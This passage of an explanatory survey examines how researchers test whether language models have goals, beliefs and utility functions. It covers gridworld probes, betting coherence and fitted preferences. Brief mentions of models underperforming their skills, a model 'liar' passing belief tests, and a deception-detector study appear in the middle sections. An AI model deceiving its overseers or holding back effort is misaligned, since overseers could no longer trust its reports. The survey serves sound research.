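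They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. A follower of Dennett can accept that the score measures fit and still consider it objective, as with Abel and colleagues' reference frames. Fit depends on both the model and the system, as a shoe's fit depends on both the shoe and the foot, but the person checking doesn't get to decide the answer.

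Representationalists have more reason to worry, because they think the score should track something inside the mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard don't think the measures are misguided. They mainly want researchers to state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions hold. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, asks mathematicians to define "goal" and "belief" precisely enough to measure them in an AI system. A definition that states its assumptions could meet that request.

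### Unwilling or unable?

A mouse that misses the cheese may not want it much, or may have a blocked nose. Maximum entropy goal-directedness treats the two alike. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them by testing a model's skills one at a time, and then checking whether it used those skills in a larger task. (Tom Everitt also worked on the earlier measure.) They define goal-directedness as

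(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its skills − random score)

A model scores 1 if it does as well as its skills allow, even if it still does badly, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

The tasks involve toy blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading of a 10 cm block is typically off by about 1 cm, so a careful builder takes several readings and averages them. If there are four blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair averages 17 cm. Suppose a model, when measuring is its only job, measures well enough to build towers averaging 16.8 cm, but the towers it actually builds average 16.5 cm. It gains 1.5 cm over random choice when it could have gained 1.8 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.5/1.8, or 0.83.

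To estimate how well the model would do if it fully used its skills, the researchers asked it only for a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 builders that made the same errors and always stacked the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights.

In the second task, the model gets the block heights and must plan two towers as nearly equal in height as possible. The third adds building the towers, with a 20% chance that an action goes wrong and a 20% chance that a Wikipedia passage interrupts the model. The last combines all of these steps with measuring the blocks. In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each model 30 times on each version with three, four and five blocks.

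Most of the models performed worse than their skills allowed, especially when they had to measure. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then, without taking them, built a tower that was not the best one available.

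The more skilled models were not always more goal-directed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than the others when building came at the end of a larger task, so they scored lower on goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes on that task but used nearly all the skill they had. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that goal-directedness is a stable trait.

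How large the shortfall seems depends partly on emphasis. A commenter on *GDM paper*, a forum post about the study, put Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and called the test mostly saturated. If so, we can't use it to tell whether the much stronger models of late 2026 are any more goal-directed than Claude 3.7.

"Unwilling" may also be the wrong word for the rest. Everitt and colleagues considered whether the models got worse as the text grew longer. They led the Gemini models through the component jobs one after another in a single conversation, and these models generally did better than when they had to organise the same jobs themselves. But developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, and a model that stops after one measurement might be pursuing that goal efficiently. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, as Everitt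 and colleagues acknowledge, so a low score doesn't mean a model has no goals.

They also told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement helped but didn't close the gap, and discouragement hurt. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar asymmetry in GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Telling the models that a task was meaningless reliably reduced their effort, whereas encouragement had mixed effects.

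Nahum and colleagues also asked the models to rate their motivation for each task from 0 to 100. The ratings predicted which of two tasks a model would choose in a separate session. They also correlated with the quality of the work, at between 0.33 and 0.41. That correlation is weaker evidence of willingness, because the models gave low ratings to tasks such as counting to a billion, which they couldn't have finished anyway.

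### Acting on the wrong map

A model can also fail because it is wrong about its situation. Someone who walks to a shop's old address is still trying to reach the shop. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for errors of this kind in GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. The model saw a whole gridworld as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. It chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7% on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference.

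In grids with no door to unlock, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from games that keys are worth having. These mistakes, like the lemonade seller's, have a pattern that a forecaster could use.

They then trained a probe, a small neural network that takes another network's internal activity as input, to reconstruct the grid as the model represented it. The reconstructed maps had only about 70% of squares correct, but they usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map.

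The figure needs a baseline before it can separate a bad map from a weak goal. In an open grid with the goal somewhere diagonally ahead, two of the four possible moves are optimal, so many of the model's mistakes would be optimal moves even on an unrelated map. In the most maze-like grids, where fewer moves are optimal, the figure was 37.4%. The decoded maps also predicted the model's moves slightly less well overall than the real grid did, at 82.5% against about 87%. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurred map to a single goal position. They also found that altering the model's internal activity at one layer didn't change its moves, so it isn't clear that the model used the map recovered by the probe to choose them.

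### Looking for goals inside

MacDermott and colleagues thought that examining a network's workings might eventually be a more reliable way to find its goals than watching its behaviour. Xu and Rivera made an early attempt in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024). They define goal-directedness by comparing two ways a system's behaviour could have arisen: someone picked a reward at random and worked out how to pursue it, or picked the behaviour itself at random. The more likely the first is relative to the second, the more goal-directed the system.

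In small decision problems with ten states, they trained classifiers to tell the two apart. The best clue was whether a system ever chose to stay where it was, since systems with a reward to pursue did so less often. For language models they used a looser analogy. They trained versions of LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, with feedback on one word-piece per answer, on ten, or on all of them, and treated sparser feedback as more goal-directed. A classifier could tell these versions apart from their internal activity, even on a different set of problems. This shows that sparse feedback leaves a trace in the model, but the trace is evidence about goals only if the analogy holds.

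Rajcic and Søgaard doubted that such methods could work at all, because different networks can pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given only the raw weights couldn't tell which task a network had learned. This suggests that a method for finding goals in one network may not work on another, though it doesn't quite refute Xu and Rivera, who used the activity inside a single kind of model.

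Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) have since got much further within one network. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, they asked Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B to write programs with two to four stages, such as checking a list of words for palindromes and then counting something. They found 122 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier text to the current position, whose output encodes the next stage before the model starts writing it. They could get a correct description of that stage from the heads' output alone, three word-pieces ahead, more than 90% of the time, though they gave credit for partly correct descriptions. When they copied the heads' output from a Python task into a C++ task, the model wrote code for the same operation in C++ up to 96% of the time.

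This comes close to the inner state that a representationalist asks for, but the model doesn't seem to keep the goal stored as it writes. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it keeps rereading the instructions, comparing them with what it has written so far, and working out again what remains to be done. When they changed what the attention heads read halfway through a stage, the model switched to a different stage.

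They also looked for persistence despite obstacles, as when Bennett's hunting animal goes after the rabbit by whatever means it can. Models of this size didn't reliably show it.

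## One language model, sixteen questions: do its answers reveal a belief

In most of the gridworld tests, the observer knew what the agent believed, so only the goal was in doubt. With a language model, an observer usually knows neither the goal nor the belief. Suppose a model recommends testing a patient for kidney disease. The recommendation may reflect a belief that the disease is fairly likely, or a belief that it is unlikely combined with a strong preference for not missing a case.

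Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease, and suppose that missing a case is *r* times as bad as testing a healthy person. The expected loss from not testing is *pr*, and the expected loss from testing is 1 − *p*, so testing is better whenever *p* is above 1/(*r* + 1). A model that assigns a probability of 40% and weights a missed case as twice as bad will recommend the test, and so will one that assigns 6% and weights a missed case as 19 times as bad.

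If we double the odds a model gives each patient of having the condition and halve the weight it puts on missed cases, all its choices stay the same. Observing its choices for more patients therefore can't separate its beliefs from its goals. Researchers have to fix one before they can infer the other. Smolin and Wilder mostly fix the goal, by telling the model what is at stake, and then try to infer its beliefs.

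### Sixteen ways to ask

Smolin and Wilder gave nine models three kinds of yes-or-no question, with 500 cases of each. The first was whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given a short profile from a US health survey. One profile describes a 70-year-old man who doesn't smoke and has neither diabetes nor high blood pressure. The second was whether a particular player was a werewolf in Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify the werewolves hidden among them. The model judged this from the transcript of a game between other language models, as one villager would have seen it. The third was whether people in one condition of a social science experiment scored higher on average than people in another.

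For every case, each model answered sixteen separate prompts. Three asked how likely the answer was to be yes: as a number, as one of five ranges, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen asked for a decision. One of these simply asked, for example, whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve spelled out the stakes in three different framings:

| Say yes if the probability is at least | Bet: points won if yes, lost if no | Missing a case is worse than a false alarm by |
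|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2, 1 | 2 times |
| 20% | 4, 1 | 4 times |
| 10% | 9, 1 | 9 times |
| 5% | 19, 1 | 19 times |

The three prompts in each row pose the same problem to an agent that wants the best average result. If a model follows the instructions, its answers should differ between patients only because of what it believes about them.

### Why the hidden number has to be monotonic

Smolin and Wilder assign each case a hidden number, *z*, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief that the answer is yes. The model's stated probability varies randomly around *z*. For each decision prompt, the chance of a yes depends on *z* like this:

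log-odds of yes = α + β × log-odds of *z*, with β greater than 0

Here α determines the degree of belief at which the model switches from no to yes, and β determines how sharply it switches. For a prompt where the switch comes at 20% and β is 2, a model with a belief of 10% says yes 16% of the time, and one with a belief of 30% says yes 75% of the time. If β is 8, those figures become 0.2% and 99%.

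Because β is positive, the relation is monotonic, meaning that a stronger belief never makes a yes less likely. Without this restriction, the hidden number could have a separate value for each of the 8,192 patterns that thirteen yes-or-no decisions can form, like the names in Dennett's file of frames. It would then record the answers perfectly without describing a belief. With monotonic decisions and perfectly sharp switches, only 14 patterns are possible, because each decision changes only once as *z* rises.

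Predicting withheld answers rules out the simplest kind of code, since nobody can look up a pattern after seeing only part of it. But a flexible enough number could still track a habit unrelated to the disease, such as accepting bets on exactly those patients the model declines to test. Requiring the number to be monotonic rules this out, because raising it must then push every decision in the same direction.

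Smolin and Wilder used 64% of the cases to estimate α, β and the other settings for each model, and another 16% to decide when to stop adjusting them. For the remaining 20%, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers to predict all thirteen decisions, and from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions, and neither did letting the curves bend as long as they kept rising.

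### How well one number predicts

The main measure of success was concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order, counting only pairs in which the model gave different answers to the same withheld prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the hidden number accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in their withheld answers. Scores broadly rose with general ability, and less capable models scored much lower.

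A mechanical rule that counted the worrying items in a patient's profile could also beat guessing, since it too would produce a single number that might rise and fall with many of the language model's answers. Smolin and Wilder therefore ran a harder test. They used the same α and β for all twelve prompts with stated stakes, and made the prediction depend on how far *z* was from the threshold the prompt implied. They then fitted this statistical model on two of the framings and predicted answers in the third, did the same with subjects, or did both at once.

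For the most capable models, these predictions still put nearly all pairs in the right order and explained about 60% to 80% of the variation. This is the most convincing result in the study, because it shows that an observer who has never seen such a model bet can predict its bets from its belief and the odds. Counting the worrying items in a medical profile would not help predict bets about werewolves. For weaker models, the predictions got much worse when the framing or the subject changed.

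Weaker models also responded to the wording of the stakes. For each prompt, Smolin and Wilder calculated the degree of belief at which a model was equally likely to say yes or no, and compared it with the threshold the prompt called for. Of the three models they plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra was the strongest and came closest to following the instructions. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B often had different thresholds for framings that should have been equivalent. Weaker models also often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to make the matching decision.

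A model like this might put a patient's risk at 25%, follow an instruction to screen anyone above 20%, and still turn down a four-to-one bet that the same patient is ill. An observer who knows that the model is reluctant to bet can infer the same belief from both decisions, even though they seem to conflict. Smolin and Wilder conclude that even the weaker models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though perhaps not in the form of probabilities. They leave open whether the reluctance is irrational, since a risk-averse agent would behave the same way.

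Asking a strong model all sixteen questions may be unnecessary, because its stated probability alone predicts a withheld answer almost as well as all the other answers together. For example, if the other answers had a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability had 0.87, the stated probability would provide 0.37 of the 0.40 gained over guessing (0.50), or 92.5%. The actual share was above 90% for the best models. For weak models, the stated probability was a considerably poorer guide.

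### Bets on the wrong side

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) found much less agreement between what models say and what they do. The study tested seven older models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models. The researchers asked each model how likely various future events were, then showed it market odds and gave it an imaginary $100 to bet with. A model that gives an event a 60% chance should bet on it if the market price implies 45%. No model chose the side its own forecast favoured in more than 79% of its bets in any version of the test, and the GPT models often chose the other side more than half the time.

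A poor understanding of betting doesn't explain this, because GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly when Pal and colleagues offered them mispriced bets on a fair coin.

Part of the disagreement with Smolin and Wilder comes from what each test counts as a failure. Suppose a model bets as if every event were 15 percentage points less likely than its forecast. Its forecasts and bets would rank events in the same order, so concordance would be high. But it would bet against its own forecast whenever the market price fell between that forecast and the lower number. Small random changes in a forecast can also move it across the market price while barely changing the ranking of a wide range of cases. The tests also used different models, and Smolin and Wilder found that less capable models were less coherent.

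None of this fully explains why some models bet against their forecasts more often than with them, since random variation alone would produce about an even split. Seeing the market odds might reasonably lead a model to revise its forecast, but moving part of the way towards the market wouldn't change which side to bet on. The models mostly chose the same side whether Pal and colleagues told them to maximise their average winnings or to be more cautious. This consistency means something stable was probably guiding their bets, but their stated forecasts were a poor measure of it.

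*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar gap. Models could often describe their uncertainty accurately, yet they acted as if mistakes carried almost no penalty, even when the penalty was severe. A model like that might rank cases well and still make bad decisions, because it doesn't adjust its decision threshold when the penalties change.

### Does a stated probability leave anything out?

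Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* to GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Bryan Wilder also worked on this study. Each model estimated the probability that a patient had a given condition and, in a separate conversation, diagnosed the patient as ill or healthy or declined to decide. If a model acts on the probability it states, that probability should reflect everything the model knows about whether the patient is ill. For example, if a model gives a group of patients a 30% risk, and those it diagnoses as ill turn out to be ill more often than the rest of the group, the model knew something that it left out of its estimate.

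All sixteen combinations of model and medical task failed this test, but most of the failures were small. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of only 5% or 6% for DeepSeek R1 and both versions of GPT-5, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices moved in a consistent direction as their stated probabilities rose. The choices clearly failed this check in only one of the sixteen combinations, Llama on childhood fevers.

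These tests don't require the researchers to know how a model weighs different mistakes. They assume only that its utility depends on what it does and whether the patient is ill, not on anything else in the patient's record. Without that assumption, any behaviour would pass, as with the thermostat that is given a point for following its own switch rule.

Yamin and colleagues show that if a model passes both tests, its behaviour on the cases tested is indistinguishable from that of a nearly rational agent with the belief it reports. This doesn't prove that the model has the belief, because a sufficiently sophisticated liar could also pass.

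### Beliefs that break the rules of probability

A model can act on its stated probabilities even if they don't fit together. Suppose it gives a patient a 10% risk if they are under 50 and a 40% risk if they are over 50, and treats the two age groups as equally likely. Its estimate for the same patient when the age is unknown should be 25%, but it gives 20%. Yamin and colleagues found much larger errors of this kind in language models than in a simple statistical predictor. The models that did well on the tests linking beliefs to decisions didn't necessarily do well on this consistency test.

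In Lewis's example of the street and the railway, a person's beliefs guide action even though they contradict each other. The same could be true here, especially if the contradictory answers come from separate conversations. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models' probabilities often break basic rules of probability when they come from different conversations, but that stronger models are mostly coherent within one. Within a conversation, a model can see the probabilities it has already stated and make the next one fit, whereas in separate conversations it has to estimate each one without seeing the others.

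The models updated poorly on new evidence. An agent following Bayes' rule revises a probability according to how much more likely the new evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Pal and colleagues gave models part of a patient's record and measured the probability they assigned to diabetes, then revealed the rest and measured it again. They also asked how likely the new details would be with and without diabetes, and used the answers to calculate what the second probability should have been. The typical gap between the calculated and measured probabilities ranged from about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability predicted the diagnosis less accurately than the first, even though the model had more information.

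Pal and colleagues made the models answer with a single letter and no reasoning, and took the probability from how strongly they favoured that letter. This may have made the results worse. *From Prompts to Posteriors* also found that models can't reliably make even simple updates without reasoning first.

*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a model to take in new evidence. Some were close to Bayes' rule, while others seemed to follow a learned shortcut and often gave better results on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the probabilities models would feed into Bayes' rule are inaccurate. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of a disease at 10% and estimates that a symptom is eight times as common among people with the disease. If the patient has the symptom, Bayes' rule raises the risk to 47%. But if the symptom is really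 only twice as common, the correct figure is 18%, and a model that departs from Bayes' rule and answers 20% is much closer.

For an interpretationist, a model's violation of a probability rule matters if it makes the model's behaviour harder to predict. To predict whether a model will recommend a test, someone can ask for its probability and compare that with the threshold, even if its probabilities for younger and older patients don't add up. But predicting how it will react to the next blood test result requires knowing how it updates its probabilities, and Bayes' rule may be a poor guide to that.

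### When nobody tells the model what matters

In twelve of their thirteen decision prompts, Smolin and Wilder told the model how to weigh its mistakes. Their results show that an observer can often infer a belief when the prompt supplies the goal, but reveal little about what the model would aim for by itself. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to infer both the belief and the goal. They used the same four models and the same kinds of diagnosis, and again let the models decline to decide. They took each model's stated probabilities as its beliefs, then calculated which relative penalties for false alarms, missed cases and deferrals would best explain its decisions.

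The stated beliefs and fitted costs together matched 61% of decisions for Llama, the lowest share, and 82% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the highest. When the researchers replaced the fitted costs with the costs the models said they used, the match fell to between 24% and 60%. So asking a model for a probability may work fairly well, but asking what it cares about works badly. However, some models almost always deferred on some tasks, and an observer could predict those decisions by assuming the model will defer, without attributing any beliefs or costs to it.

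Yamin and colleagues then told the models which costs to use. The fitted costs usually moved towards the instructed ones, but some stopped short, some went too far, and a minority moved the wrong way. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely of the four to end up close to the instructed costs. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model is pursuing exactly the goal it was given.

The researchers also tried changing only the belief, by putting the true probability in the prompt. If beliefs and goals were separate, the models should have applied the same costs to a better probability. Instead they deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. Predictions that changed the belief but held the costs fixed were no use; their correlation with the actual improvement was −0.26. Allowing the costs to change as well raised the correlation to 0.75, partly because the researchers estimated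 the new costs from the same decisions whose results they were predicting. Telling a model the probability seems to change more than its estimate of that probability.

### When the belief changes with the text

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* claims that context changes a model's beliefs more easily than a person's or an animal's, and illustrates this with an experiment. In the instructions at the start of a conversation, the researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen and was hard to talk out of it. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. When the instructions described a far-fetched situation, such as guarding secret documents under the White House, the researchers could nearly always get Gemini to give its real identity by telling it to stop role-playing.

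The researchers think that the first prompt really changed what Gemini believed about itself. An observer who assumed it still believed it was Gemini would have called its answers lies. The comparison with humans is a little unfair, because a person who is told they are someone else has a lifetime of memories to the contrary. A model has only its training and the text in front of it, so it may be quite reasonable for it to believe the text.

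Smolin and Wilder avoided most of this problem by giving a model the same facts in all sixteen prompts. But a model's context also includes what it has already written, so they ran a separate experiment to see how much that matters. They chose 30 cases from each subject and asked Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 to reason about each one, without asking for a probability. They collected five pieces of reasoning per case from each model, then continued from each piece five times and asked for a probability, which gave 750 answers per model and subject.

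About half of the variation between answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning the model was continuing from. For example, answers might cluster around 30% after reasoning that focused on the patient's age, and around 15% after reasoning that focused on his good health. This figure is only a share of the variation, so it doesn't show how large the differences were.

In a second version, the researchers collected twenty pieces of reasoning per case and followed each with all sixteen prompts. They could predict a model's answers better, sometimes much better, from other answers that followed the same reasoning than from answers that followed different reasoning about the same case. Reading what a particular run has written so far therefore helps predict what it will say next. But answers that followed different reasoning usually helped too, so runs of the same model tend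 to have similar beliefs, whether one attributes those beliefs to the model or to the single instance.

### Beyond a single yes or no

All of Smolin and Wilder's questions had two possible answers, and each called for one decision. A single probability can represent a belief about whether a patient has kidney disease, but not a coding chatbot's beliefs about why a program fails, because there may be dozens of possible causes and hundreds of things to try. Yamin and colleagues give a version of the monotonic condition for more than two possibilities, but it no longer simply means that a stronger belief makes a yes more likely, and they tested only the case with two possibilities.

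The Werewolf questions also interrupted the game to ask about one suspect. Someone playing the game has to consider what the others believe and how they will react. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent's actions in such settings depend on its beliefs about the other players as well as its preferences, so an observer has more unknowns to infer from the same moves.

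Models' beliefs may also become less orderly as a game goes on. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared how models updated their beliefs with what Bayes' rule requires, using both the models' statements and estimates of their beliefs from internal activity. The internal estimates followed the rule more closely at first, but the match fell to less than half its initial level by the tenth round of simple games and by the third turn of more complicated ones.

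## Forced choices between outcomes: do language models have a utility function

In most of the experiments on belief, the prompt told the model how bad each kind of mistake would be. To find out what a model prefers without being told the stakes, researchers can describe two states of the world and ask which it would rather have. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The model had to answer with only "A" or "B". The researchers tried to recover a utility function from the answers and concluded that language models have value systems that become more coherent as the models get larger.

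### From answers to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair 20 times, ten times with each outcome listed first, so that a habit of favouring the first option would cancel out. A model might choose the parrot over a coffee mug in 16 of the 20. An ordinary utility function can't represent this, because it would have the model choose the parrot every time. They therefore used a random utility model, in which an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with a spread σ. On each occasion, the model picks whichever outcome happens to have the higher utility. This gives

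P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

Suppose the parrot averages 0.9, the mug 0.3, and spending three hours translating legal documents −0.3, each with a spread of 0.5. The model should then choose the parrot over the mug 80% of the time, and the mug over translating 80% of the time. It should therefore choose the parrot over translating about 96% of the time, which an experimenter can check. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs. By default, the researchers asked about roughly 9,000 of them, picked to be as informative as possible, and held some back to test the fit.

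They tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models, ranging in ability from Qwen2.5 0.5B to GPT-4o. GPT-4o's fitted utilities correctly predicted which outcome it would usually pick in 92.0% of held-out pairs, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. Across models, this accuracy correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. More capable models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, while the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%.

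By Dennett's criterion, this is a real pattern. Predictions that are right 92% of the time save about 0.6 bits per pair compared with random guessing, or about 75,000 bits over all the pairs. Specifying an average and a spread for each outcome, at ten bits per number, would take only 10,000 bits.

Two further results support the idea that the utilities are more than a summary of the model's answers. When an outcome was a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, larger models gave it a utility closer to the average utility of its possible results, as a coherent agent would. In larger Llama models, a probe could predict the utilities from the model's internal activity as it read a single outcome, almost as accurately as the fitted utilities predicted the choices.

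Random choice is an easy baseline to beat. The larger models' utilities resembled each other's, which Mazeika and colleagues think is due to overlapping training data. A forecaster could therefore predict many of one model's answers from another's, or perhaps by asking which outcome most people would call better. Comparing the fitted utilities with these predictions would be a tougher test of what the utilities add. If the simpler predictions did just as well, that wouldn't show that the model lacks the preferences, since people share most of theirs too.

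### Why a fitted utility comes cheap

Philosophers often object that anyone can fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) discuss this objection in *Incoherent Values?*, citing the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, and argue that the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases.

Taken literally, the objection is too strong. Ten outcomes give 45 pairwise choices, which can come out in about 35 trillion ways. Only 3.6 million of these, or about one in ten million, follow a strict ranking, so a model's choices could easily have failed to fit one. An interpreter can always make the choices fit by describing the outcomes more finely, so that "a parrot instead of a mug" and "a parrot instead of $10" count as different outcomes, but Mazeika and colleagues didn't do this.

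The objection is stronger against what they actually did. Their utility function is a table with an entry for each outcome. It can predict a choice between two listed outcomes that haven't been paired before, but not a choice involving an outcome that isn't listed. If we know that someone wants a generator because of power cuts, we can predict without asking that they will prefer a reliable one. We can't predict this from the table, because it doesn't include the reason they want a generator.

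The form of the question may also create some of the preferences. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare different numbers of lives saved in different countries, and calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared GPT-4o's answers on a four-point scale with no neutral option and a five-point scale with one. The four-point scale produced a ranking of countries, but on the five-point scale GPT-4o consistently valued the lives equally. A scale without a neutral option can therefore make a consistent habit of breaking ties look like a preference.

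Tie-breaking alone wouldn't explain a rate of ten to one, but the way the rate is calculated can exaggerate a slight bias. The utility of saving *N* lives in a country follows the curve *a* ln *N* + *b*. If two countries have the same *a* but their *b* values differ by 0.23, the exchange rate is e^(0.23/*a*). With *a* at 1, that is 1.26 lives to one. With *a* at 0.1, which means that utility barely changes with the number of lives, it is ten to one. An extreme rate may therefore reflect this insensitivity to numbers rather than a very low value placed on American lives.

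### One hundred ladders

Ajayi and colleagues started from the same collection of outcomes and kept those with a property that could vary from worse to better. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-rung ladder with the original in the middle. One ladder, for instance, ran from a poor generator to an excellent one. GPT-5.5 then checked the ladders, and the researchers kept 100. They had each model compare every rung with the same 30 statements about other things, 20 times each, again swapping the order halfway. That came to about 420,000 questions per model.

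If a model prefers a plain generator to a holiday, it should also prefer a better generator to the holiday. So as the rungs rise, the share of trials in which the model picks the generator should never fall. Here are two possible curves, based on an example of theirs, with the number of wins out of 20:

| Rung | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
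| Fails | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 18 |

The second curve fails because the model picks the fifth rung less often than the fourth, although the difference is a single trial. Each model produces 3,000 curves, one for each ladder and comparison statement, and its score is the percentage that pass.

The average over 16 model configurations was 59.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 80.1%, and a version of GLM-4.5 that had not been trained as an assistant scored lowest, at 10.1%. When Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to choose directly between two rungs of the same ladder, the models chose the higher one 97.3% of the time on average.

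The GPT-5.4 family allows a comparison of size and reasoning. The last two columns show the percentage of curves with a statistically reliable upward trend, which is a softer measure:

| Model | Passes, no reasoning | Passes, reasoning | Trend, no reasoning | Trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |

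Reasoning before answering helped at every size, and the smallest model with reasoning passed more often than the largest without it. Size didn't help consistently, since Mini beat the full model both with and without reasoning. This is only weak evidence against the claim that coherence grows with scale, because developers often train small models to imitate larger ones. Reasoning also didn't help GLM-4.5 Hybrid, which fell from 79.5% to 70.7% when it reasoned first.

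The newer models do at least as well as older ones on the original test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the utility fitting with seven recent models and outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and 94.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. So the same model can look much more coherent on a fixed list of outcomes than on the ladders.

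### Is one reversal enough to fail?

Part of that contrast arises because a curve has six steps. If each step had an independent 94% chance of going the right way, all six would do so only about 70% of the time.

Random variation makes the test even harder to pass. Suppose a chooser's true chances of picking each rung exactly match the passing curve (10%, 20%, 35% and so on up to 90%). Its preferences are perfectly orderly, but if each of its 20 answers is an independent draw, the counts will come out in the right order only about 40% of the time. The test result therefore depends on chance as well as coherence.

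The models Ajayi and colleagues tested probably weren't much like this chooser. The researchers set the sampling temperature to zero, so the software always took the most probable next word, and they report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1. Repeating the same question ten times therefore adds little random variation. A dip is more likely to come from a consistent response to some detail of the wording, or from a habit such as picking whichever option comes first, which would give a rung exactly ten wins out of 20.

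The test is also too lenient on flat curves. A model that picks the holiday every time, however good the generator, gets a curve of zeros and passes. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest pass rate, but its average curves are notably flat, and with reasoning only 58.0% of its curves show a reliable upward trend. In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning raised the pass rate but reduced the number of reliable trends. Some of the improvement may therefore come from flatter curves rather than more orderly responses to the rungs.

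The models do better on less strict measures. On average, 77.2% of curves had a reliable upward trend. The best-fitting curve that only rises or only falls explained 93.2% of the variation in win rates, although a curve that moves steadily in the wrong direction would score just as well on this measure.

For an interpretationist, the held-out test matters most. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple formula to 80% of the pairs on each ladder:

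log-odds of picking the rung = α + β × (rung − 4) + γ

γ is a separate number for each comparison statement, since some are harder to beat than others, and β measures how much each rung helps. Unlike a table of utilities, this formula could also be used to predict choices for an eighth rung. They then predicted the other 20% of pairs. The concordance of these predictions, the measure used in the sixteen-question study, averaged 91.8%. When they shuffled the rung numbers, it fell to 66.4%, which is above 50% because γ still accounted for how hard each comparison statement was to beat.

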